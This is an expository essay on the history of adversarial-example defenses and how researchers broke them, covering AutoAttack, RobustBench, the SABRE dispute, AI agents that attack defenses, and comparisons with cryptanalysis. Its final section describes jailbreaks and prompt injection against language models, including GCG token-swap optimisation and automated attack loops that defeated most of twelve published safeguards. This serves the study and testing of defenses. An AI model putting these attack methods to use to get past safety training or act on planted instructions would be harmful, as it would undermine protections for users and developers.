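Here z_y is the logit of the true class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. Suppose the three highest logits for an image of a truck are 12 for "truck", 9 for "dog" and 2 for "cat". The loss is −(12 − 9)/(12 − 2) = −0.3, and it rises above zero once "dog" has a higher logit than "truck". If a defense multiplies every logit by 100, the loss is −300/1,000, which is still −0.3. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss and aims it at nine wrong classes in turn.

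The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, as the Carlini–Wagner attack does. The fourth, Square Attack, is score-based. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries per image.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from recent papers, and 48 of them had lower accuracy than their designers had reported. The other model's accuracy differed from the reported figure by 0.03 points. Accuracy was more than 10 points below the reported figure for 13 models and more than 30 points below it for eight. It was also lower than reported for all nine randomized models they tested separately. Mądry's adversarially trained model lost only three points, from 47 to 44 percent. Running several attacks mattered a great deal, since one model kept 89 percent accuracy under the cross-entropy version of PGD and none under the version with the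 new loss.

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses and said it was not the ultimate attack. For example, it reduced the accuracy of the k-Winners-Take-All network, whose output jumps constantly as the image changes, to 18.5 percent, whereas an attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed for that defense reduced it to 0.16 percent. Most of AutoAttack's reduction came from one of its component attacks, Square Attack, while another, FAB, did not fool the network on any image. Against ME-Net, however, AutoAttack came close to the tailored attack, reducing accuracy to 18 percent compared with 15 percent.

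### The RobustBench leaderboard

RobustBench ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues, who run it, repeat the test on each submission. To be listed, a model must generally have nonzero gradients, give the same output every time for the same input, and not run an optimization loop before it answers. These rules exclude most of the designs that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018. Croce and colleagues reasoned that such defenses need attacks designed for each one, and they preferred a narrower list with reliable figures. RobustBench makes an exception in principle for defenses with a proof of robustness.

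Designers who know the test in advance can also fit a defense to it, even without meaning to. To limit this, AutoAttack flags results that may be unreliable, and the leaderboard accepts lower figures from anyone who finds a better attack. It lists the lowest known accuracy for each model alongside the AutoAttack result. For the best model of 2020, the AutoAttack result was 65.88 percent and the lowest known accuracy was 65.87 percent.

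*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the CIFAR-10 ranking at 8/255 listed 98 models in July 2026, none newer than 2024, and that the best had 75.28 percent robust accuracy. The table tracks the leading models under AutoAttack.

| Year | Method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Adversarial training | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | The same, with extra images | 89.7% | 59.5% |
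| 2020 | Larger network, extra images | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2023 | Synthetic images | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| 2024 | The same network, with MeanSparse added | 93.6% | 75.3% |

Robust accuracy rose by about 22 points between 2017 and 2020 and by about nine in the next four years. In his 2024 talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini said that extrapolating from the results in 2020 would have suggested about 90 percent by 2024. He said that progress had "plateaued" and that the problem might have been too hard. The lack of entries for 2025 and 2026 is weaker evidence of a limit, because the leaderboard would also stop changing if people stopped submitting to it.

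### More data and more computation

Almost all of the gains came from larger-scale adversarial training. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained the 73.7 percent model on 300 million synthetic images, compared with the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. Because they attacked every training image with ten steps of PGD, each round of training took about nine times as much computation as usual.

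They also asked how far this could go. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted the results to

loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second, but neither affects E. Better synthetic images lower both B and E. Even with perfect images and unlimited computation, the fitted curve levels off near 90 percent robust accuracy. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

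In a small study, human volunteers also labelled only about 90 percent of the attacked images correctly, because the attack had changed roughly one image in ten so much that the original label no longer fitted. Goodfellow had justified the perturbation budget by arguing that small changes keep the label correct. At 8/255 on these tiny images, that assumption fails often enough that a perfect classifier would not score 100 percent. A model that scores 75 percent is therefore about 15 points below human performance, rather than 25.

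The last step in the table needs more caution. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) took the 73.7 percent network and added a filter before each activation function. They measured each channel's average and standard deviation over the training images, and the filter replaces any value close to the average with the average itself. If a channel averages 0.40 and the cutoff is 0.05, a value of 0.43 becomes 0.40, while 0.50 stays the same. This removes small variations that an attacker could exploit, but it also makes the filter's slope zero near the average. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that this masks the gradient. They report that MeanSparse also helped against black-box attacks, and that their adaptive attack lowered its accuracy only slightly. However, designers' own adaptive attacks have often missed weaknesses in their defenses, so 73.7 percent is the safer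 figure for what adversarial training has achieved.

Making a model robust still lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel found that the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models scored on average 5.9 points lower on these images than the best ordinary classifier, which scores 99.5 percent.

### Certified defenses

A certified defense avoids the problem of failed attacks because its guarantee does not depend on anyone's skill at attacking it. The most widely used method for large networks is randomized smoothing. The defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image, classifies many noisy copies, and answers with the class that wins most often. If the winner takes a share p of all possible draws, no change with an L2 length below

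R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed value falls with probability p. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, it is 1.28, so the certified radius R is 0.32. To cover RobustBench's L2 budget of 0.5, the winner would need 97.7 percent of the draws.

The guarantee works because changing the image only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap. In the worst case, the attacker moves the image straight toward a flat border with another class. A shift of length r then lowers the winning class's share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half until r reaches R. The guarantee holds for any network, so a better attack cannot break it. The defender estimates p from a sample, which leaves a small, stated chance that the certificate is wrong.

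But the radii are small. An L2 length of 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each color value by only a little over two brightness levels, while RobustBench's L∞ budget allows eight. More noise increases σ but makes the images harder to classify, which lowers p. In 2020 Croce and Hein judged that certified methods could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large budgets.

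On easier data, a proof can nearly determine a network's robustness. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on an MNIST network whose designers had proved a robust accuracy of at least 93.32 percent at an L∞ budget of 0.3. The attack reduced its accuracy to 93.96 percent. The true robust accuracy must lie between these two figures, so no future attack can lower the result by more than 0.64 points.

Certification also improved. In his 2022 slides, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini named certified robustness on ImageNet as the result that had surprised him most. He compared six years of work on training robust networks with a single diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise. Smoothing needs a classifier that works on noisy images, and putting a good denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier produces one.

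### Four versions of SABRE

Reviewers still accepted defenses with no robustness, even with a standard test and a published checklist available. SABRE, by Alec Diallo and Paul Patras, appeared at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer security conference. It filters an image to remove adversarial noise before classifying it. Diallo and Patras reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 succeeded 11 percent of the time against SABRE and 29 percent of the time against the best earlier defense.

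Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, pointed to results for the SABRE defense that no correct evaluation could have produced. SABRE kept about 93 percent accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every image gray. On a speech dataset, its accuracy rose from 84 percent without an attack to 96 percent under attack. Carlini gave GPT-4 the 2019 checklist and screenshots from the SABRE paper, and the model identified both problems.

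The cause was a misuse of BPDA, a 2018 technique for attacking defenses that have no useful gradient. SABRE's filter had a useful gradient, but the evaluation code wrapped the filter in BPDA, which replaced that gradient with a much worse one. Carlini removed the wrapper by changing one line, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to zero.

Diallo and Patras accepted that this attack worked and released new code that first rounded each color value, which they said they had always meant to include. To keep a gradient, they had written their own rounding function, but it contained an error. Apart from scaling, it returns a whole number minus e·x, where x is the input and e is a small constant. Its slope between jumps is therefore −e, even though the output rises with the input over longer distances, so an attacker who followed the gradient would move away from the adversarial examples. This time BPDA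 was the right tool, and after Carlini added one call to it, the attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image, though on a model he had trained himself because the designers had not supplied one. On MNIST, where the new code turned every pixel black or white, the attack succeeded only 21 percent of the time. Earlier researchers had reported 13 percent for that kind of rounding alone, so adding SABRE appeared to weaken the defense.

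In late May the designers released a third version, along with a CIFAR-10 model they had trained. This version rounded values to eight levels inside the filter, which made the gradient zero. Carlini turned the rounding off while he searched for adversarial examples and turned it back on to test them. The model's accuracy on them was zero, and he published the break the same day.

The fourth version, released on June 4, had no rounding. Running the designers' PGD attack on it raised accuracy to 100 percent. Carlini reasoned that reversing the attack's steps should lower it, so he put a minus sign in front of the step size. In the demonstration he recorded for his 2024 talk, the modified attack reduced accuracy from 92 percent on unaltered images to 5 percent (4 percent in his paper), below the 10 percent expected from random guessing.

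Diallo and Patras replied to an early draft that covered the flaws in their evaluation, and Carlini printed the reply in full. They objected to using a language model to judge research. They said accuracy was higher under attack because SABRE filters more strongly when there is more noise, and so also removes noise that was in the original data. They agreed that, with a budget of 0.5, perturbations defeating any classifier exist in theory, but said that an attack might not find them. They had taken "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks for each image, as AutoAttack does, and considered attacks designed against SABRE outside the paper's scope.

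That last answer shows a risk of having a standard test. Croce and Hein had presented AutoAttack as a complement to adaptive attacks, but Diallo and Patras used it as a substitute. They also conceded the main issue in their point about the budget, since a white-box claim covers every perturbation within the limit, including those a particular attack misses. They also said that gradient-free attacks were outside their threat model, and Carlini answered that anyone who can compute a gradient can also ignore it.

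The code kept changing, so it was unclear what anyone was attacking. Diallo and Patras had first told Carlini that the rounding was a necessary part of the defense, then that the version without it matched the original experiments. The fourth version did not reproduce the published CIFAR-10 result of 93 percent under PGD. Carlini sent Diallo and Patras adversarial examples for that version and wrote that they had been unwilling to check the examples.

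### Agents that attack defenses

Each break of SABRE took a single small edit to its code. The effort went into reading the code, noticing that the gradient was wrong and finding the line responsible. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *AutoAdvExBench*, to measure whether AI agents could do this. An agent here is a language model that can read and write files, run programs and decide what to do next from the results.

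The benchmark has 75 implementations of defenses for images. Of these, 51 are real research code and 24 come from a Google self-study course, which rewrote published defenses to be short and easy to analyze. For each one, the agent gets the code, a working version of the classifier, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return 1,000 altered images. It can also get the paper that proposed the defense, but in early trials the paper did not help.

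A program can score the answer by measuring the changes, running the defended classifier and counting the correct labels. Few research tasks are this easy to grade. If an agent does nothing, average accuracy stays at 85.8 percent.

The benchmark counts an attack as successful if it reduces a defense's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on unaltered images. It ignores what the designers claimed, whereas a defense is usually called broken when it falls short of those claims. If a defense is 90 percent accurate on unaltered images and its designers correctly claim 40 percent under attack, an agent that reduces it to 40 percent still succeeds. Reducing the same defense to 50 percent would not count, even if the designers had falsely claimed 80. Carlini and colleagues also warn that they may have run some defenses with poor settings, so a successful attack does not definitively show that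 the published method fails.

General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defenses. The researchers then built an agent that works through four steps, much as a human attacker would. It gets the defended classifier to run, makes it differentiable, tries a single gradient-sign step to see whether the gradient is useful, and then extends this to a full PGD attack. The best model on real code in the March 2025 version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, progressed as follows:

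| Step | Real defenses completed, of 51 |
|---|---|
| Classifier runs | 31 |
| Classifier is differentiable | 22 |
| One-step attack works | 13 |
| PGD attack works | 11 |

In 29 of the 40 failures, the agent never got a gradient to follow, and in 20 of those it never got the classifier to run. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. Other failures were closer to the errors human designers had made. In one case, the agent replaced a non-differentiable step with an invented gradient that added up the pixels. When a gradient existed but pointed in a useless direction, the agent never found a way to fix it.

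Results improved within months. In the ICML version of *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that an ensemble of agents broke 37 percent of the real defenses and 87 percent of the simplified ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30 and 79 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, broke almost as many of the simplified defenses, 75 percent, but only 13 percent of the real ones, so most of the improvement was in dealing with untidy research code.

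These scores are from mid-2025 and are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. As of March 2026, the project's public log of attacks, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, listed no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Models could also have seen published breaks of some of the benchmark's defenses in training. This probably didn't inflate the 2025 results much, since giving an agent the attack paper directly did not raise its success rate much, but a more capable model might make better use of published breaks.

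Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". That still holds for programs limited to a fixed list of attacks. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a program that chooses and combines attacks automatically, but the program uses existing attacks and does not study how a new defense works. The agents, however, adapt to each defense by reading its code, replacing the parts that block the gradient and checking whether the new gradient helps the attack. By 2025 they could do this for a substantial minority of real defenses, so the 2020 claim is wrong as a general statement.

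The ensemble's failure to break 63 percent of the real defenses does not show that breaking them takes a human. Some may be robust, since the collection includes adversarial training, and many of the failures recorded in March were ordinary software problems. Cost is not much of an obstacle either, since model use in March cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense. By comparison, Carlini said in his talk that he needs about two days to tell whether a defense works. Agents have since begun to invent attack methods as well as apply them. In *Claudini* (2026), they designed white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing ones.

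## What made public breaking possible, and where the comparison with cryptanalysis fails

Five conditions could explain how a few researchers broke so many defenses in public. The first is a fixed artifact, meaning code and weights that stay unchanged so that everyone attacks the same thing. The others are a threat model that designers and attackers agree on, a way for anyone to check whether an attack worked, gradients that let attackers use a general search method with little compute, and venues that publish breaks. The record supports some of these better than others. Attackers nearly always had an agreed threat model and an easy check, but they often lacked working code, and reviewers were less keen on breaks than the 2018 best paper award for a paper reporting them suggests.

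### Code was often missing

Withholding code gave a defense little protection, because attackers could rebuild it from a good description. When Athalye and colleagues wrote their 2018 paper, only four of the nine ICLR groups had released complete code: Mądry's, Guo's, Xie's and Ma's. Four of the seven defenses the attackers broke had no complete public code, so they rebuilt those from the papers, as Carlini and Wagner had done with most of the ten detectors they attacked in 2017.

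Rebuilding defenses took up most of the attackers' time and introduced mistakes, such as the faulty copy of stochastic activation pruning. In the 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues pointed out that an eight-page conference paper has little room for every detail of a defense, and suggested treating the source code as the definitive description. They also wanted the exact weights the designers had tested. Training the same network twice gives different weights, so an attacker who has to train a new copy can't compare results exactly.

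By 2020 this had improved. All thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues attacked had code, either public or available on request. But code also goes out of date. To collect defenses for *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues began with 612,495 papers from the previous ten years. Software narrowed these to 1,652 that might propose a defense, though a fairly high share were false hits. The researchers then chose by hand 211 papers that definitely proposed a defense, had code, and differed from one another. They required the defenses to differ because an attack on one of the dozens of variants of adversarial training would probably work on the rest. The drop from 1,652 to 211 therefore doesn't show how many designers kept their code private.

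The researchers then spent a few hours on each defense and got the code from only 46 of the 211 papers (22 percent) to run. Outdated libraries and missing instructions caused most of the failures, and the researchers stress that they are not claiming the other papers contain errors.

So attackers could break a defense without a fixed artifact, but having one made breaks faster and harder to dispute. SABRE's code was public throughout 2024, but it was released in four versions, and the argument became about which version counted. Cryptographers have less trouble with this because a cipher is a written specification with a few fixed numbers, and two people who program it correctly will get identical outputs, even decades apart. A defense also depends on millions of trained weights, which are too many to print in a paper.

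### Claims precise enough to be wrong

Athalye and colleagues' example of a testable claim is 90 percent accuracy when the attacker may change each value by up to 0.031 and has full white-box access. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so 1,001 wrong answers refute the claim, including those the model gives without any attack. The claim also specifies in advance how large a change is allowed and whether the attacker may read the code.

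If the designers had claimed only that their model resists small changes, they could have answered any attack by saying that the change wasn't small. If they had set no limit, anyone could have refuted them by swapping in a different picture. Carlini and colleagues likewise wrote in the 2019 guide that defenses without a threat model are often either impossible or trivially easy to falsify.

The rules everyone agreed on were not very realistic, however. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found the same rules in well over fifty papers. The attacker receives a random image and may change it only within a small distance. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need a change that nobody could notice, and found none. People who illegally stream a boxing match can crop the picture or refilm a television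 screen, because their viewers don't mind. Spammers make their images from scratch. Many papers used the example of a stop sign altered so subtly that only a self-driving car misreads it, but someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down.

An attacker can also submit unaltered images until the model gets one wrong, and adversarial training makes this easier. Mądry's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model gets about 13 percent of unaltered images wrong, compared with 5 percent for the undefended network that Athalye and colleagues trained. The attacker would need about 8 tries on average against Mądry's model and 20 against the undefended one.

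Gilmer and colleagues then tested Mądry's MNIST defense, which nobody had broken under its own rules, against an attacker who only had to keep the digit recognizable. An attacker who could change the background pixels by any amount reduced its accuracy to zero. An attacker without the model's weights could fool it by drawing a line across the image at a random angle, which took a median of six tries. Neither result broke the defense, because Mądry's group had made no claims about such changes.

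The 2019 guide's reply is that resisting small changes is a necessary minimum. This is correct if real attackers have the same access as the attacker in the tests. But someone uploading banned pictures to a social network may not have the model's weights and may lose the account after one failed attempt, so a model that fails white-box tests might still stop that person. The reply also doesn't address the accuracy that defenses lose on ordinary images.

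Goodfellow co-wrote both papers, which conflict less than it may seem. Gilmer and colleagues accepted that measurable rules had made follow-up research easier, but added that the best solutions had only optimized the agreed measure and did not seem to help under other rules. Precise, widely shared rules were enough for public breaking, but the rules' realism matters to anyone deciding whether to use a defense that survives.

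One reviewer with a security background thought the rules were still too vague. In reviewing the 2020 study by Tramèr and colleagues, the reviewer complained that "white-box" did not specify whether the attacker could obtain training data, gradients, class scores or only labels.

### A check that anyone can run

Designers can test an attacker's images on their own model, so they seldom disputed that an attack had worked. The disputes that did arise, in 2018 and over SABRE, were mostly about what the designers had claimed or which version of the code they meant. The mistake over stochastic activation pruning lasted two years because the attackers had checked their results on their own copy of the defense. Running the attack on the designers' version would have exposed the error, but the complete code was not available when the attackers wrote their paper.

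Many other tasks have no such check. Carlini and colleagues note in *AutoAdvExBench* that it is hard to measure an AI agent's skill at software engineering, so researchers measure something related, such as the share of simple bug reports it resolves.

### What the gradient contributed

Computing the gradient takes only about as much computation as a few runs of the network, because one backward pass gives the slope for every input number at once. An attacker without the gradient could nudge the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image one at a time, but each step would take thousands of runs.

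It is also general. In *The Adversarial Mind*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview, Carlini described almost all attacks, other than prompts that people type by hand, as gradient descent in which the attacker chooses what to maximize and which algorithm to use. He compares each new defense with a long mental list of past failures to see which it resembles. He broke a defense from the 2024 IEEE security symposium, evidently SABRE, in an hour or two.

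Still, attackers who broke defenses usually had to repair, average or replace the gradient first. Carlini and colleagues note that attacks that don't use the gradient can also break many of the defenses in their benchmark. Those attacks need another signal, such as a class score that rises slightly when the attacker makes a little progress.

A good cipher gives no such signal, because decrypting with a key that is wrong in only one bit produces text as meaningless as any other wrong key would. Cryptographers have standard methods of attack, but Carlini explained that the designers of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, could give arguments that these methods would fail against it. Most designers of adversarial-example defenses in 2017 had not properly tested their defenses against known attacks.

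### Who gets credit for a break

Carlini and colleagues write that academics typically do not count breaking a single defense as a "research contribution". Published attack papers instead tend to reveal a new kind of failure in many defenses at once, which is why they cover eight, nine, ten or thirteen defenses.

Even breaking thirteen defenses might not have been enough. The NeurIPS reviewer who objected to the 2020 study's lack of new techniques thought its main problem was limited significance, since earlier papers had already shown that such defenses often fail. The reviewer also advised dropping some of the thirteen to make room for a fuller account of the most interesting ones. That is reasonable advice for an ordinary conference paper, but leaving defenses out could have made it look as if the attackers had chosen the easy ones.

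With so little reward, the work fell to a few people. Carlini told Cognitive Revolution that papers he had co-written had probably broken more image-classifier defenses than all other papers combined. He attributed this mostly to enjoying the work and getting to it before others did. *AutoAdvExBench*, which he co-wrote, counts over thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Even if half of its 1,652 candidate papers don't actually propose defenses, published breaks would cover only a small fraction of the defenses. Nobody has publicly attacked most of the rest, so the lack of a published break doesn't show that they work.

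### SIKE

Cryptographers treat the breaking of a single scheme differently. NIST, the US standards agency, runs a public competition to choose encryption methods meant to resist quantum computers. NIST's *Workshops and Timeline* (2017) lists six conferences for it between 2018 and 2025. To agree on a secret key using SIKE, one of the candidates, two people each follow a secret route from one elliptic curve to another and publish the curve where they finish. Each also publishes where their route sends certain agreed points, because the other person needs these to complete the calculation.

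The underlying method dated from 2011. According to *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2023), the best general attack using an ordinary computer took a number of steps that grew with the fourth root of a prime number p. In the SIKEp434 version, p has 434 binary digits, so the attack would have taken roughly 2¹⁰⁸ steps.

SIKE advanced to the fourth round of NIST's post-quantum standardization process on July 5, 2022. On July 30, Doge Protocol (2022), in *Key recovery attack on SIDH*, alerted NIST's public forum to a new attack by Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru. The attack recovered a SIKEp434 key in about 62 minutes on one processor core. It used the extra points that the two parties publish during a key exchange and an existing theorem about gluing and splitting elliptic curves.

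The larger versions were hardly any safer. By the old estimate, SIKEp751 should have been about 2⁷⁹ times as hard to break as SIKEp434. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, reported that breaking it took about 20 hours. The attackers' published code also solved, in under five minutes, a challenge for which Microsoft had offered $50,000.

SIKE had a fixed specification, a precise claim and a result that anyone could check, but there was no easy way to search for an attack, and breaking it took eleven years. The break earned plenty of credit. According to Feisty Duck's *The end of SIDH and SIKE*, Chris Peikert, a leading expert on post-quantum cryptography, called it "a monumental result", and Castryck and Decru presented it at Eurocrypt, one of the main cryptography conferences. The difference in credit between this break and those of adversarial-example defenses is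 partly justified, because SIKE was one of a few remaining candidates for a standard that much of the world might have used, whereas a typical defense is one of hundreds and may have no users.

The case also shows the limits of the test Schneier had recommended to amateurs, which was years of analysis by the best cryptographers. SIKE had been through several rounds of expert review. Rainbow, another candidate in the competition, had been broken a few months earlier. But researchers found both flaws during the competition, before the schemes became standards, and the news report *Post-quantum encryption contender is taken out by single-core PC and 1 hour* noted that the four algorithms NIST had already selected relied on different mathematics.

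### Breaks that nobody can carry out

Cryptographers also count an attack as a break when it is far too slow to use. AES-128 has a 128-bit key, so trying every key takes up to 2¹²⁸ attempts. Carlini said in the interview that cryptographers would call the cipher broken if someone found the key in 2¹²⁷ attempts, which is half the work but would still take longer than the universe will last. They set the threshold there because attacks tend to improve. By his rough estimates, a determined person can manage 2⁶⁰ steps on one machine and a nation could perhaps manage 2⁸⁰.

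A recent example is HAWK, a candidate in NIST's process for digital signatures. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), researchers at the company used an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find an attack that significantly weakens it. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the model worked for about 60 hours and gave these estimates of the work needed:

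| Version | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² |

Attacking either of the two larger versions is still impractical. HAWK was nevertheless withdrawn 17 hours after the attack became public, according to the newsletter qtonicquantum, though its designers had known about the attack since June.

Anthropic's researchers also improved an attack on a shortened version of AES. AES scrambles its input in repeated rounds, and cryptographers attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin the full cipher has left. This lets them track the shrinking margin for years before a cipher is broken.

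### The lattice results of November 2026

A larger result followed in November. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reported that Anthropic had used unreleased Claude models to find a theoretical quantum attack on lattices with extra algebraic structure. Lattice cryptography hides a secret in a regular grid of points with hundreds of dimensions, where it is hard to find the grid point closest to a given position. Some of NIST's standards, including ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use lattices with this extra structure, which makes them more efficient.

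Anthropic showed the results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, two weeks before publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the attack runs in quasi-polynomial time. If the number of structured components is fixed and each has size n, the cost grows as

n^O(log n)

This growth is much slower than exponential. If the number of operations were exactly n raised to the power log₂ n, doubling n from 256 to 512 would raise it from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, whereas exponential growth would square it, to 2¹²⁸.

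The panel estimated that, with its additional overhead, the real attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest versions of the two standards, vastly more than the best earlier attacks need. The standards also keep n at 256 and gain security by adding components, so the improvement for large n doesn't apply to them directly. The panel concluded that the attack falls far short of compromising the standards, and NIST (2026) said on December 3 that it remained confident in them.

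The panel still expected the attack to improve soon. It advised people to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, choose the highest security level they can, combine schemes that rest on different mathematics, and build systems that let them replace a failed scheme quickly. It also asked AI companies to report which systems had resisted their attacks, what they had tried and how much effort they had spent. People who attack adversarial-example defenses have rarely published such records, though in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues described their failed attempts.

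### Claims without a margin

Nobody working on adversarial examples would treat an attack that needs more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations as news. Defense designers usually run the strongest attacks they have and publish the remaining accuracy as their claim, so any better attack refutes it. For this reason, AutoAttack lowered nearly every published figure it was tried on, including the one for Mądry's CIFAR-10 model. A cryptographer would call that claim broken, but researchers on adversarial examples regard the model as the one that held up.

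The accuracy that remains is also low for a security system. Carlini pointed out that 70 percent robust accuracy tells an attacker to try about four times. If each attempt uses a different picture and has a 30 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of four works is

1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76%

For the best model on RobustBench, at 75.3 percent, it is still 68 percent.

Cryptographers can easily add a safety margin. AES with a 256-bit key, for example, would remain safe even if an attack cut its effective key length by more than half. Making a classifier more robust lowers its accuracy on ordinary images and requires much more training. Carlini thought this was the main reason the comparison with cryptography might fail, since a cipher only has to resist attack but a classifier also has to be useful.

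Claims about ciphers also differ from claims about adversarial examples in how they treat computing time. Trying every possible key will always find the right one, so a cipher's security depends entirely on how long the search takes. Claims about adversarial examples usually put no limit on computing time. Athalye and colleagues argued that a defense is no more robust because finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one. Yet designers who hid the gradient were in effect relying on the search taking too long. Against k-Winners-Take-All, a 2020 defense built to have no useful gradient, the search took two million runs of the network per image, or about 2²¹. A cipher that could be broken with that little computation would be considered completely insecure.

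### What happens to the survivors

AES has no general proof of security. According to Carlini, it came out of decades in which cryptographers repeatedly proposed designs, attacked them and repaired the parts that failed. NIST's post-quantum competition runs a similar process on a schedule. Candidates drop out when attackers break them, and NIST standardizes some of the survivors, which companies and governments then adopt.

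Adversarial training survived the attacks of 2018, and the leading models on RobustBench still use it, but no agency has made it a standard. In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues knew of no applied work that had used the usual rules to secure a real system. Certified defenses don't fill this gap either, because according to the 2019 guide, their proofs generally cover a specific set of images and give no guarantee about other images, which are the ones a user cares about.

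Adversarial-example defenses were not competing to become a standard, so there was no shortlist to direct attackers to the most important designs and no deadline for choosing between them. When a defense was broken, its designers lost only a reported result, and they could publish a different defense the following year.

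## 2023–2026: the practice meets language-model defenses

Few people ever depended on a published defense for image classifiers, but a great many people use products protected by language-model safeguards. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce what it was trained to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party plants text in an email or web page, and a model that reads it while working for a user acts against that user's wishes.

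### Adversarial examples in text

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, treated jailbreaks as adversarial examples. Like an altered image, a jailbreak is an input chosen to make a neural network produce a particular output, so the methods developed for images ought to apply. However, jailbreaks had no perturbation budget, because they don't have to resemble an innocent prompt. The attacker also needed a new loss, because harmfulness has no differentiable measure. Carlini and colleagues maximized the probability that the reply would begin with a chosen toxic phrase, and found that when it did, the rest of the reply was toxic too.

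Some models accept pictures as well as text, and PGD attacks on the pictures succeeded every time. With text alone, two existing attacks that could change 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) succeeded at most 8 percent of the time against Vicuna, a small model trained to avoid toxic output.

The attacks could have failed against Vicuna because the model was robust or because they were weak. To find out, the researchers ran an older model, GPT-2, on huge numbers of short inputs and recorded those that produced a rare output. They then tested whether the attacks could find any input that produced the same output. A solution existed in every case, but the better attack found one only 11 percent of the time, or 31 percent with ten times as many tokens. Its failure against Vicuna was therefore not evidence that the model was robust.

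Text is hard to attack with gradients because it is discrete. An attacker can brighten a pixel by 1 percent, and the gradient predicts the effect fairly well, but there is no word 1 percent of the way from "dog" to "truck". The model turns each token into a list of numbers, and the gradient shows how to adjust that list, but almost none of the adjusted lists correspond to a real token. Moving to the nearest real token is often too large a change for the gradient to predict its effect.

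*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced a partial solution, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which uses the slope only to shortlist token swaps. At each step, the attacker estimates the effect of every possible swap, runs the model on a batch of promising ones and keeps the best. A typical attack on 20 tokens takes 500 steps with 512 runs each, or 256,000 runs of the model. PGD had needed only 20 steps to do most of its damage to Mądry's image classifier.

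The resulting strings were mostly gibberish, but some that worked on Vicuna also worked on commercial models. In his talk *Are aligned language models adversarially aligned?*, Carlini suggested that Vicuna had served as an unintended surrogate for ChatGPT.

Later evidence suggests that the gradient contributed little to GCG. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, used GCG to write prompt injections against agents built on small open models. On one of these models, a version of GCG that proposed swaps at random succeeded about 33 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for the version guided by the gradient. In their main tests on the same model, GCG succeeded 24 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for an attack in which another language model, without access to the weights, wrote and revised injections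 in plain English. Strings that GCG had found on the small models worked on GPT-5 less than 1 percent of the time.

### Twelve defenses

In October 2025, fourteen researchers attacked published language-model defenses, as researchers had done with adversarial-example defenses from 2017 to 2020. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that their attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the twelve defenses they tested. The designers of most of the twelve had reported attack success rates near zero.

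All the attacks ran the same loop of proposing inputs, scoring them, keeping the best and revising. They differed in what did the proposing:

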